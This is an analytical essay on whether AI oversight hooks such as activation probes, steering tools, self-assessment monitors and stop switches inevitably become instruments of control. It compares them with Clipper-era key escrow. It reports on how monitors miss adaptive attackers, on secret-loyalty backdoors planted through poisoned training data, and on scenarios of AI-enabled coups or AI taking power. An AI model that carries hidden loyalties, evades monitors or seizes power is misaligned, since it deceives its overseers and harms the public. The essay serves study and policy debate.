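# Do oversight hooks inside AI models inevitably become control hooks?

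## What an oversight hook is, and what the claim says

An oversight hook is access that developers build into an AI system so that someone can watch the system, change its behaviour or stop it, for safety or legal reasons. It becomes a control hook when whoever holds the access uses it to impose their will beyond its original purpose. Some people think every oversight hook becomes a control hook, whatever its developers intend.

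A company that serves a chatbot to millions of people might run a detector on its servers. The detector reads the model's internal state while the model writes an answer, and alerts staff when that state looks like deception or help with a cyberattack. Engineers can change the answer by adjusting that state, and staff can cut off any user. These powers seem reasonable for a company to have over its own product, but other people, or the same people with other motives, could come to use them. An executive could point the detector at customers who talk to journalists. A foreign spy agency could break in and secretly adjust answers. A government could order the company to cut off an opposition party.

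Much of this equipment already exists. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic. Detectors on the model's internal states come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and people who can intervene.

### Where hooks attach

The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training, and they normally stay fixed while it answers questions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it, so hooks are most useful to a company that keeps its weights private and serves the model over the internet. Manheim and Homewood point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that a developer that publishes its weights generally has no oversight of what others do with the model. Other people can also remove the model's controls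 by training it further.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. They carry a lot of information, some of it about the user. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool that translates activations into readable text. The text included traits such as the user's gender or occupation when the context revealed them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the tool's output suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. That clue led the team to a batch of faulty training data, the kind of problem people want oversight to catch.

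A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator gives a chatbot before the user's messages. Users usually do not see it. Because it is ordinary text, an operator can rewrite it without knowing how the model works internally.

An output filter checks the model's answer before the user gets it and can withhold the answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses the broader term "text monitor" for a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. Running a second model about as capable as the first over every conversation could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

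### Read, write and stop access

The holder of a hook is the person or body with authority to use it. Hooks differ in what they let the holder do. Read access lets the holder see what a model does or computes, write access lets them change the model or its behaviour, and stop access lets them halt the model or cut off users.

For read access, the standard example is the probe, a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings fed into probes that Google now runs on the public versions of Gemini. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe costs very little: the best ones did about as well as a full language model acting as the monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. (They did not do much against attackers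 who kept adapting their prompts.)

Two features of this work bear on the claim. First, price used to limit how many conversations a company could inspect closely, but probes are cheap enough to mostly remove that limit. Second, the method isn't specific to hacking. The probe learned to tell harmful from harmless using examples the team had labeled. A team that supplied examples of political dissent would get a probe for dissent, though how well it would work is an open question.

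Demand for this kind of access is growing for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that because newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down, reading their visible reasoning catches less, and inspecting their activations directly becomes more urgent.

Overseers can also get read access by asking the model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a human should look at it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially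 harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

Users never see that exchange. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report whose headline presents the system as secret round-the-clock surveillance, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation each night and passes accounts with several serious ones to its safety team. One business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US clearing house for such cases. The secrecy makes the system harder to evade. When the same system was tested as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which phrases set it off and try again. Concealing from targets when the hook fires therefore helps it catch criminals, but would also conceal any abuse of the hook from them.

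The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built is a simple example of write access. One half turns activations into text, and the other turns text back into activations. The team asked Claude to finish a rhyming couplet about a carrot and found signs that it planned to end on "rabbit". They edited the text to replace the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs is called steering. Here it worked about half the time and produced some odd phrasing. That is too unreliable for a propaganda operation, but the team needed only an edit and a subtraction to change activations with a tool they had built to read them.

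Stop access is the easiest to understand. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which the company's researchers run a model, and that halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the suspect job. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. This is a sensible default against a runaway model, but it also means that anyone able to knock out Control Room can halt the company's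 frontier research.

In practice, the kinds of access tend to come together. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) releases a free software library that runs probes on a live model and lets a probe abort a request before the next word appears, so it provides both read and stop access. The operator chooses in a configuration file which internal values to capture and which probe receives them, so watching for something else requires a new probe and an edit to that file. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests individual neurons in openly available models both as detectors and as means of steering. As detectors, they generally beat keyword search but usually fell short of classifiers trained for the job. At steering, they did about as well as trained methods. A company that wants its safety staff to have read access without write access therefore has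 to enforce this through permissions.

### Oversight and control as Manheim and Homewood define them

People use the words "oversight" and "control" loosely, and Manheim and Homewood wrote their paper partly because regulations such as the EU's AI Act rely on terms that lack clear definitions. They define control as operational work, done before or while a system runs, to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them and gives people reasons to avoid the next one.

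They add that oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control. In their example, an anomaly detector that alerts a person prevents harm only if that person can then intervene. They also accept that whether something counts as oversight or control can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a human inspector at the end could count as an automated line under oversight, or as one larger system with control inside it, and management decides which.

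Under these definitions, "oversight becomes control" is true of much preventive oversight from the start, and this is no cause for alarm. A probe that aborts a request is control, and so is a system prompt. Oversight hooks and control hooks, as the terms are used here, differ in purpose, not timing. An engineer who halts a dangerous training job exercises control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, but uses an oversight hook for its intended purpose. A manager who searches last month's conversations to find a whistleblower acts after the fact, so the search would count as oversight under their definitions, but the manager has turned the records into a control hook.

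### Three routes from oversight to control

Access can slip from its purpose in three ways:

- Holder misuse: the authorised holder uses the hook for a purpose that nobody granted. The research organisation Forethought, writing about how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that a few people at an AI company could gain exclusive access to its most dangerous capabilities, and that models with secret loyalties could be very hard to detect. This is a forecast and not a record of events, but people in that position would probably hold the company's hooks too.
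- Outside takeover: someone who never had authority, such as a foreign intelligence service, gets hold of the hook and uses it.
- Compelled use: the holder uses the hook because a government or court orders it.

Defences against one route may do nothing about the others. Better security keeps out spies, but it doesn't stop an executive who already has access or help a company that has received a court order.

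Compelled use is also hard to classify. If a company builds a probe to catch hackers and a government orders the company to use it to look for dissidents, that use is clearly outside the hook's purpose. But some hooks exist so that the authorities can use them, so a lawful order to use one is within its purpose. Anyone counting abuses has to decide first which compelled uses count as abuse, or the count will mostly reflect their opinion of the government.

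The worry about AI hooks draws on two older kinds of access. Lawful interception is wiretapping that a network operator must make possible for authorities with legal permission. The operator builds this capability into the network in advance, so it exists even when nobody has permission to use it. Key escrow means keeping a copy of an encryption key, or a means to recover it, with a third party so that authorities can read the messages. The messages then stay private only as long as the third party guards its copy and releases it only to the right people. Both are mainly forms of read access, so they are a closer precedent for probes and stored conversations than for steering.

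### Three readings of "inevitably"

The weakest reading is that every hook can be misused. Supporting it requires showing that, for each kind of hook, at least one of the three routes is open, either by demonstration or by an argument from how the hook works. A single design that closed all three routes would refute it. This reading is probably the easiest to defend, but it settles the least, because master keys and ambulances can also be misused.

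A stronger reading is that most hooks will be misused. Stories of abuse cannot establish this, since hooks that work for decades without incident don't make the news. It would help more to know how many hooks of a given kind were in service, for how long, and how many were abused. Audits that cover every use of a system are therefore better evidence than scandals. A low count of abuses would count against the reading if it came from thorough audits, but would be almost no evidence if the system kept no records. A clerk who looks up a former partner and a ministry that tracks its opponents are both cases of holder misuse, but they shouldn't carry the same weight in an argument about AI.

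The claim gets its force from the reading that every hook must be misused. Past cases can't prove that misuse is inevitable, so defenders of the claim need a mechanism. The simplest is that risk accumulates over time. Suppose a hook that has not yet been misused always has at least a 2% chance (an invented figure) of being misused in the next year. The chance that it has still not been misused after n years is then at most 0.98 to the power n, which is about 82% after ten years, 36% after fifty, and approaches zero. If the yearly chance instead starts at 2% and halves every year as safeguards improve, the total risk stays below 4% however long the hook exists.

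The claim depends on whether the yearly risk of abuse has a minimum that no design or institution can reduce, and whether the hook stays in place long enough for that risk to matter. Evidence for such a minimum would be abuse that keeps recurring at a similar rate after each round of reform. Evidence against it would be a lasting fall in the rate after a specific design change, under audits good enough to detect better-hidden abuse. Without a time limit, someone defending the claim can answer any clean record by saying "not yet". A hook that its owner removed after twenty years would be a counterexample if someone could show that its record was clean.

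## The general argument that access for oversight becomes control

The case for inevitability usually has three premises:

1. The techniques behind a hook work equally well for good and bad purposes.
2. Access to many people or systems at once attracts attackers.
3. Institutions and their aims change, while the access they built remains.

These premises don't quite establish that every hook will become a control hook. They imply that people will have the means, the motive and plenty of time to misuse a hook, but people could still leave a particular hook alone. Misuse is inevitable only if the risk also adds up faster than anyone can reduce it.

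### Techniques that serve any purpose

Alignment means making a model behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools". Before training, developers filter out unwanted documents, and a filter that removes pages with obscene words can also remove pages about a massacre. Later they train the model on examples of good and bad answers, so the people who choose the examples decide which values it learns. Once the model is running, hidden instructions and output filters shape or block what it writes.

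China's internet regulator, for example, reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers can train a model to refuse these the same way they train it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about tools that locate and edit features inside a model, which can reduce its biases or make them worse.

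This premise seems right about techniques, but it is less true of a hook that a company has already installed. A probe trained to detect cyberattacks can't find dissidents, so someone would have to train a new one. A switch that can only halt research jobs can't slant an answer about Taiwan. Repurposing a hook takes some mix of labelled examples, engineers and permissions, and each requirement gives somebody a chance to notice or refuse. How much protection this offers depends on the hook. Ball and Hackemann rate the filtering of training data as very expensive and hard to change, with deep effects on the model. By contrast, anyone who controls the system prompt can rewrite it in minutes.

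Another defense of the premise is that oversight always serves somebody. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for example, refers to halting a system that acts "in unwanted ways" but does not specify whose wishes count. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that a model which reliably pursues its developer's aims may leave users with less control, because it can refuse their instructions. On that reading, as on Manheim and Homewood's definitions, the claim is trivially true.

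So the claim needs a separate standard of misuse. Ball and Hackemann propose that a use counts as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see it nor contest it. The human-rights test looks workable. The private-interests test would also cover a company that quietly makes its chatbot recommend the company's own products, which is objectionable but not what most people fear when they say oversight becomes control.

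### Concentrated access and the attackers it attracts

A hook on a popular chatbot could give access to the conversations of everyone who uses it, not just to one person's laptop. Cryptographers made this argument against key escrow in reports published in 1997 and 2015, and it seems to fit the AI market well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026).

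Concentration raises the reward for a successful attack, but it may also lower the chance of success, because a large company can afford better security than a small one. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger. The concentration also comes from the market, not from the hooks, so intruders would still want the weights if these companies removed every hook.

Concentrated access also attracts governments, which don't need to break in to use it. Ball and Hackemann point out that a country with a large market can make companies follow its rules as a condition of operating there. A company might then apply the strictest country's rules to everyone to avoid paying for a separate version for each region. But a government that wants to censor AI also has cruder methods that don't need a hook. China, for example, keeps Western models out altogether.

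### Institutions that change and access that stays

A safety team builds a monitoring system under one chief executive and one government, and later executives and governments inherit it. Its use can then shift gradually from oversight to control. A law might require companies to block "harmful content", and later officials might widen the definition a little at a time, which is known as function creep. Ball and Hackemann think political trends make this more likely. They cite research showing that the average level of liberal democracy has fallen to where it was in 1985, and Freedom House's finding that internet freedom has declined for 15 years in a row.

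Institutions can also improve. Courts, constitutional rights and laws such as the EU's AI Act restrain the holders of hooks, at least where states are willing and able to enforce them. But this doesn't refute the premise, which is true if the hook has even one bad holder at any time.

The claim that the access remains is weaker. AI hooks become obsolete sooner than the equipment in a telephone exchange, because a probe reads the activations of one model, and a developer that replaces the model generally has to train a new probe. The staff, the permissions and the system for producing probes do carry over, but a company could dismantle these too, or a law could make the authority to use them expire unless a legislature renews it. Organisations probably don't often throw away tools that still work, but they keep them out of habit, not because the technology forces them to.

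### How the risk adds up

Together, the premises make it plausible that a hook carries some risk every year. A constant yearly risk accumulates even if a hook has only one way in, and many hooks have more than one. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements of real hooks.

Suppose a hook has n access points, such as staff accounts or servers. Each has a chance p of compromise in any given year, independently of the others and of earlier years. One access point gets through one year safely with probability 1 − p. For the hook to stay safe for T years, this has to happen nT times, so the chance of at least one failure is

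1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

With p = 1% and T = 10, a single access point gives about a 10% chance of failure, and twenty give about 87%. Because n and T appear only as a product, twenty access points for ten years are as risky as one access point for two hundred years. Removing nine-tenths of the access points or making each one ten times safer would lower the 87% to about 18%.

These figures are for a constant p. If the risk can vary, let p_t be the risk in year t, and assume the years are independent and p_t is always below 1. The chance that the hook survives forever is the infinite product (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)…, which is zero if and only if the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … grows without limit.

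Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the chance of surviving T years is at most e^(−(p_1 + … + p_T)), which goes to zero as T grows if the sum diverges. If the sum is finite, then after some year the remaining risks add up to less than one half, so the chance of any failure after that year is also less than one half. The hook has some chance of surviving each of the finitely many years before that, so its chance of surviving forever is above zero.

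There are at least two ways to keep the sum finite. One is to retire the hook, which sets every later p_t to zero if the access really ends. A forgotten administrator account or a stolen archive of conversations would leave some risk. Another way is to reduce the risk quickly enough, for instance by halving it every year.

A slower decline may not be enough to prevent eventual failure. If the risk each year is 1% divided by the year number (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on), the sum of the risks diverges and failure is eventually certain. But the chance of failure would take roughly 10^30 years to reach one half, so a failure can be inevitable in the strict sense and still be too remote to matter.

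Therefore, not every oversight hook is certain to become a control hook. But a hook with an 87% chance of failing within ten years is a bad hook, whether or not it is certain to fail eventually.

Splitting authority, so that a hook works only if several independent parties agree, lowers the risk considerably. Suppose each of three keyholders has a 1% chance (p) of going bad in any year, and the hook fails only if at least two go bad in the same year. The yearly chance of failure is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03%, and the ten-year chance is about 0.3%. This assumes that somebody checks the keyholders annually and replaces any who have gone bad. Without these checks, bad keyholders accumulate and the ten-year chance is about 2.6%.

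The assumption of independence matters even more, because the keyholders might all run the same software, answer to the same boss or live under the same government. A 0.5% yearly chance of an event that compromises all of them at once would raise the ten-year risk from 0.3% to about 5%. Nearly all of that risk would come from the shared event, so recruiting more keyholders of the same kind would barely help. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* raises a similar concern about the AI market, where a failure at one of the few big providers could spread to many companies.

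| Arrangement (illustrative) | Chance of failure within ten years |
|---|---|
| One access point, 1% a year | about 10% |
| Twenty access points, 1% a year each | about 87% |
| Two of three keyholders, with yearly checks | about 0.3% |
| Two of three keyholders, without checks | about 2.6% |
| Two of three keyholders, with yearly checks and a shared risk of 0.5% a year | about 5% |

The model probably fits break-ins best. It fits government orders poorly because one order can cover all twenty access points, and an election or a coup can raise the yearly risk from near zero to near one.

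### How much a hook adds to its holder's power

The argument so far depends on the number of failures, regardless of how much difference each one makes. A common reply to the inevitability claim is that a developer who holds the weights can already retrain the model to do almost anything, so a hook adds little to the developer's power. On this view, a hook matters for the marginal access it gives, meaning what the holder can do with it that they couldn't do otherwise. Marginal access varies a lot between holders.

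The reply is strongest for developers. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave openly available models a hidden loyalty to a particular politician through ordinary training on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. They needed the weights, but no probe or steering tool. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that technical staff at AI companies often retrain models for research, and that any such retraining could produce a model that ignores its official rules.

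But retraining a model doesn't reveal which customers talk to journalists, so easy read access to every conversation gives even a developer something new. A developer is also made up of many people. An executive who wants a slanted model has to find engineers and computing time and then get the result released, and somebody along the way might object. A control panel that alters answers in seconds would remove most of those people from the process. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat largely because they may already have the permissions they would need, or be able to demand them.

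An operator, meaning a business that builds a product on another company's model, can usually write the system prompt and see its own users' conversations but has no access to the weights or activations. A steering tool would let it change the model's behaviour without leaving written instructions that a user could extract or a former employee could leak, which is a real increase in power. An operator that runs an openly available model on its own servers already has the weights, so in this respect it is in the same position as a developer.

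An outside auditor starts with little more access than an ordinary customer. Forethought wants auditors to get comprehensive access to models' internals and training data, and ideally also to the training code and its change history. That would greatly expand auditors' access, and an auditor with weak security would give attackers another way in. The company can limit the danger by granting read-only access and by letting auditors examine the model before release, when there are no users to spy on.

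An intruder has no authorised access, so any access a hook provides is a gain. This is true even for a thief who has stolen the weights, because the weights provide only a private copy, while a hook in the live service reaches real users. An intruder could also attack the monitoring itself. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites research in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, with so little loss of robustness that testers could miss it.

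Governments only partly fit this list. Ball and Hackemann note that they typically can't build leading models and have to act through the companies. A hook adds to a government's power mainly by removing a company's best excuse for not following an order, which is that it is unable to.

So the reply works for developers as organisations, but much less well for individual employees or anyone outside. It also leaves a trade-off, because outside auditors are one of the main checks on a developer but are also among the people who gain the most new power from a hook.

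### Controllable AI and the concentration of power

A broader version of the argument, sometimes called the alignment trap, applies to controllable AI in general. Rulers have always depended on other people, which limits their power. Officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, informants can make things up, and officials can leak or stall. AI systems that reliably do as their owners wish would remove these limits, so work that makes AI easier to control also helps whoever ends up controlling it. Controllable AI is also easier to sell, and the revenue speeds up development.

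Forethought's report works out the most detailed version. Besides secret loyalties and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities, it describes a third way in which AI more capable than top human experts could help a small group seize power: leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. (A secretly loyal system appears to serve an institution while it works for one person.)

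The three routes can reinforce each other. In one of the report's scenarios, a chief executive replaces human researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation passes that loyalty to its successors, and the military eventually buys some of them.

Forethought argues that the danger exists whether or not alignment works. If it works, people can align AI to one person. If it fails without anyone noticing, somebody might still attempt a coup with AI systems that later take power for themselves. The April 2025 report concerns AI well beyond what existed then, and two of the three routes also need governments or armies to deploy such systems widely. The argument seems largely sound about what becomes possible, but it doesn't establish how likely any of this is.

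It also gives little support to the idea that people should stop building oversight hooks. Forethought recommends adding more of them, including logs of how AI companies use their own models, audits of models for secret loyalties, and off-switches under human control for autonomous weapons. It objects to hooks that a single person can control, so it recommends spreading them among company staff, outside auditors and different branches of government, with security strong enough to stop a chief executive.

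Uncontrollable AI might also be worse than controllable AI. It could gather power for its own ends, and it would be no less able to copy itself or coordinate with its copies. Whether rule by a human dictator with obedient machines is better than rule by the machines presumably depends on the dictator, but few people would choose to be ruled by machines to avoid a human dictator.

It probably helps to separate kinds of safety work, because techniques that make models obey their owner are of great use to a would-be dictator, while experiments that demonstrate a danger are of little use.

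### Hidden loyalties and inspection

Removing oversight would also leave secret loyalties in place, since a model can have one whether or not anyone can look for it. Defenders of hooks sometimes say that only inspection would find these loyalties, and the evidence partly supports this.

Lamerton and Roger trained models that encouraged users towards violence or sabotage when the user had extreme views and acting on them would benefit the chosen politician. This loyalty appeared in about 70% of new test conversations that met both conditions, in at most 2.5% of those where the user's views didn't fit, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

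The team then tried black-box tests, in which an auditor can send prompts and read the answers but can't look inside the model. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor didn't know whom the model served, even if the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result across all techniques and models was 17%.

Checking the training data did better. A language model rated 100 random training conversations for how worrying they looked. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven rated most worrying were poisoned. When about one in thirty-two was poisoned, one of the three rated most worrying was. These numbers are tiny, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger suggest that reading activations might work too, though they didn't test it. They also warn that a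 more sophisticated attacker could craft poisoned data that looks harmless.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that a secret loyalty, unlike accidental misbehaviour, always has a beneficiary, which gives some hope of detecting it. Auditors could list the suspects and test each one. This would take a lot of testing, because they would have to pair every suspect with every plausible trigger, and each pair could take dozens of test conversations.

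The case for looking inside the model rests partly on principle. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that black-box monitoring can't detect knowledge a model holds but doesn't express. This seems right, but such knowledge may still be hard to find in the activations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 56 models with planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It was a black-box tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of models, but barely changed it or lowered it on harder ones. The investigator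 was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often struggled to separate useful evidence from noise, so a stronger one might benefit more from the same tools.

The claim that only inspection can find hidden behaviours is therefore too strong, at least if "inspection" means reading activations. Ordinary questioning can miss a narrow loyalty almost completely, but better questioning finds some hidden behaviours, and the training data may reveal what is hidden in the finished model. None of these checks requires write access to a live service or access to users' conversations.

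## Key escrow designs and what analysis of them showed

Key escrow was an attempt to let governments read private conversations without giving anyone else access, and cryptographers have argued for three decades about whether anyone can build it safely.

The dispute began in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary phone and encrypted calls, scrambling them with a secret number called a key. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the US government feared criminals would use it. Officials persuaded AT&T to switch to a new chip from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and agreed to buy many of the new devices at over $1,000 each. The government announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993.

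Other manufacturers had a reason to follow, because US law treated strong encryption as a munition that required an export licence, and the government was willing to allow Clipper exports. Inside the US the chip was optional; the Federal Register notice (1994) that made it a government standard described its use as "totally voluntary".

### How Clipper worked

In September 1994, Denning and Smid described the system in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST, the US standards agency, and Denning had reviewed the design as an outside expert.

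1. Officers from two escrow agents met in a secure facility, where a computer generated a secret 80-bit device key, K, for each chip. The chip also received a serial number and a "family key" common to all Clipper chips.
2. The computer split K into two parts, A and B, with K = A ⊕ B. (The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 wherever they differ.) One part went to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury. Either part alone says nothing about K, because for any possible K there is a second part that would produce it.
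3. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a fresh session key, which encrypted the conversation. Each chip encrypted the session key under its own K, added its serial number, encrypted the result under the family key and sent it along with the call. This package was the Law Enforcement Access Field.
4. An agency with a court order would tap the line through the phone company. If the call was encrypted, a special computer would open the outer layer of the field with the family key and display the chip's serial number.
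5. The agency would send that number to both escrow agents, certifying its legal authority and how long the authority lasted. A government lawyer had to confirm this. Officers would then bring the two parts of K on floppy disks, and the computer would combine them, unlock the session key and decrypt the call.
6. The agency had to erase K by the end of the authorised period and confirm this to the escrow agents.

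Denning and Smid acknowledged potential users' fear that "the hooks which provide authorized government access could be exploited or abused". The designers responded with many safeguards, including safes that took two people to open, a log of every request and audits by the Justice Department. These were meant to make the risk of unauthorised access negligible, but Denning and Smid did not assess whether they would.

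One weakness of these steps was that K was tied to the chip rather than the warrant, so anyone who kept K could decrypt every call they had ever recorded from that chip. A 30-day warrant limited access to 30 days only if the agency erased the key. In the first version, an officer had to erase it, though the designers planned to automate this.

### A hook that fails at its job

In 1994 Blaze showed that users could defeat the access field and still use Clipper's strong encryption. NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and was still the only one of its kind.

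Perhaps so, but the finding shows that an oversight hook can fail at oversight and keep all of its risks. The government would be unable to decrypt the communications of criminals who defeated the field, but the two agents would still hold the keys of everyone who used the chip as intended, and a corrupt official or a spy could obtain those keys. The same would be true if criminals bought a different product. The Gemini probes may have a milder version of this problem, since they do little against attackers who keep adapting but still process everyone else's conversations.

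Clipper was a commercial failure. Only AT&T ever made a full product with it, and it needed a dedicated chip at a time when encryption in software was becoming almost free. The government gave up on key escrow by the end of the 1990s, although NIST did not formally withdraw its *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) until October 2015. When Denning and Smid wrote, the escrow agents had not yet released any operational keys. Clipper's history therefore provides almost no evidence of how often people misuse escrowed keys, and the case against escrow has had to rest mostly on analysis.

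### What follows from the requirements

The standard analysis is *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), written by eleven security experts, including Blaze. It examines governments' general demand for fast access to encrypted data without the user's knowledge, rather than particular designs. When the demands revived, all eleven experts and four new colleagues wrote *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015).

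Some of their arguments are close to pure logic. If escrow lets a third party recover a message, it creates a way to read the message that the user doesn't control and that wouldn't otherwise exist. This holds for every escrow design, but it supports only the weakest reading of the inevitability claim, that somebody could misuse the hook.

In a system with forward secrecy, two phones create a new key for each call and destroy it afterwards. A spy who recorded the call and later steals everything on both phones still can't decrypt it. If the police must be able to decrypt old calls, something that can decrypt them has to survive, and somebody can steal it. The group wrote in 2015 that giving the police access to a year of past data puts all of that data at risk.

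Escrow does seem to conflict with forward secrecy, but only if the police want access to past messages. A government that wants to read only what a suspect sends after a warrant is issued does not need anyone to keep old keys. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) states that all *known* methods of escrow are incompatible with forward secrecy, which leaves open the possibility of a better method.

Abelson and colleagues also noticed that giving a third party the key to read messages can let it forge them too. Many modern systems use the same temporary key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so a third party with the key can create messages that appear to come from the sender. Engineers could avoid this by separating the two functions, but that would double the computation and create more opportunities for mistakes.

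### What the experts predicted

In 1997, Abelson and colleagues expected a worldwide escrow system to involve thousands of products, thousands of organisations holding keys and, in the US alone, more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might request them. For each request, staff would have two hours to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the dates, and to deliver the right key securely. They called it "inevitable" that such a system would sometimes release a key in response to a fraudulent request or release the wrong key.

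That is a good prediction about scale. If one request in a million goes wrong and there are a million requests, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. However, an occasional error isn't enough to turn an oversight hook into a control hook, because the wrong key might go to an honest officer who sends it back.

They also expected hidden flaws, because escrow makes encryption much more complicated and even simple encryption is hard to get right. They pointed out that most escrow proposals up to then had turned out to have weaknesses, including those from the NSA, which was possibly the best cryptographic organisation in the world. By 2015 they thought the problem was worse. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test the access features, and testing would be hard because the police would use the features in secret.

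The prediction about concentrated targets is partly logic and partly guesswork, since a store of everyone's keys is obviously valuable but may also be well defended. Splitting the keys, as Clipper's designers intended, would help. The 1997 group replied that splitting at least doubles the cost of holding the keys and creates another point to attack, because the parts still have to be brought together somewhere. In 2015 they added that police demands for speed would make it impractical to split keys or keep them offline. They also expected problems with insiders, and saw no reason why escrow staff would be more honest than other people in sensitive jobs.

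Finally, if one government gets access, others will want it, and Abelson and colleagues thought this might be the greatest obstacle. A British developer whose app is popular in China might have to give the Chinese police access, and French companies might not use a product to which the FBI holds a key. Giving each country the key to phones sold there wouldn't cover travellers, who are often the people of most interest in terrorism cases.

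Nobody has tested these predictions at full scale, because nobody built the system. The closest evidence comes from telephone companies, which have had to make wiretapping possible. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) reported that state actors and others had exploited weaknesses related to this requirement in "a small but troubling number of cases". These cases show that such exploitation happens, but not how likely it is.

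### The case for access

*Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), by a committee of the US National Academies, sets out law enforcement's case for access to encrypted data. In this view, companies now encrypt phones and messages by default, so even criminals who take no precautions benefit. Terrorists and foreign rivals pose serious threats. More and more evidence exists only in digital form, and other sources of evidence often aren't good enough. James Comey, when he was director of the FBI, also argued that it was better to design access in from the start than to improvise after a crime.

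Past warnings of this kind have turned out to be wrong. In 1992 an FBI unit predicted that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. Blaze found that investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. But these figures don't show that the complaint is wrong today, because they predate the spread of encrypted messaging apps to billions of people, and official statistics don't count wiretaps that police never bothered to request.

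A better argument for access is that an official route with safeguards might do less harm than the alternatives. Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, points out that the lack of a lawful way in pushes police towards hacking tools that exploit unknown software flaws, or towards secretly adding themselves to a conversation. Neither method leaves a record that would show whether its use was lawful. Hacking tools can also leak. The National Academies cite secret software flaws that thieves reportedly stole from the CIA and the NSA, and that became public in 2016 and 2017.

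Blaze draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts. He thinks encryption has pushed the police towards more accountable, targeted methods, because breaking into one suspect's computer takes effort and can't easily be repeated for a whole population. The FBI reportedly paid about $1 million to get into one iPhone after the 2015 San Bernardino attack. That price is a serious obstacle to solving ordinary crimes, but it also rules out mass surveillance. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one worries more about unrecorded abuse against a few people or recorded access that could reach everyone.

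The National Academies committee didn't choose a side. It proposed eight questions for any plan:

- Does it give investigators access at the scale, speed and reliability they need?
- What does it do to security, both for the affected devices and more widely?
- How does it affect the privacy and rights of suspects and of everyone else?
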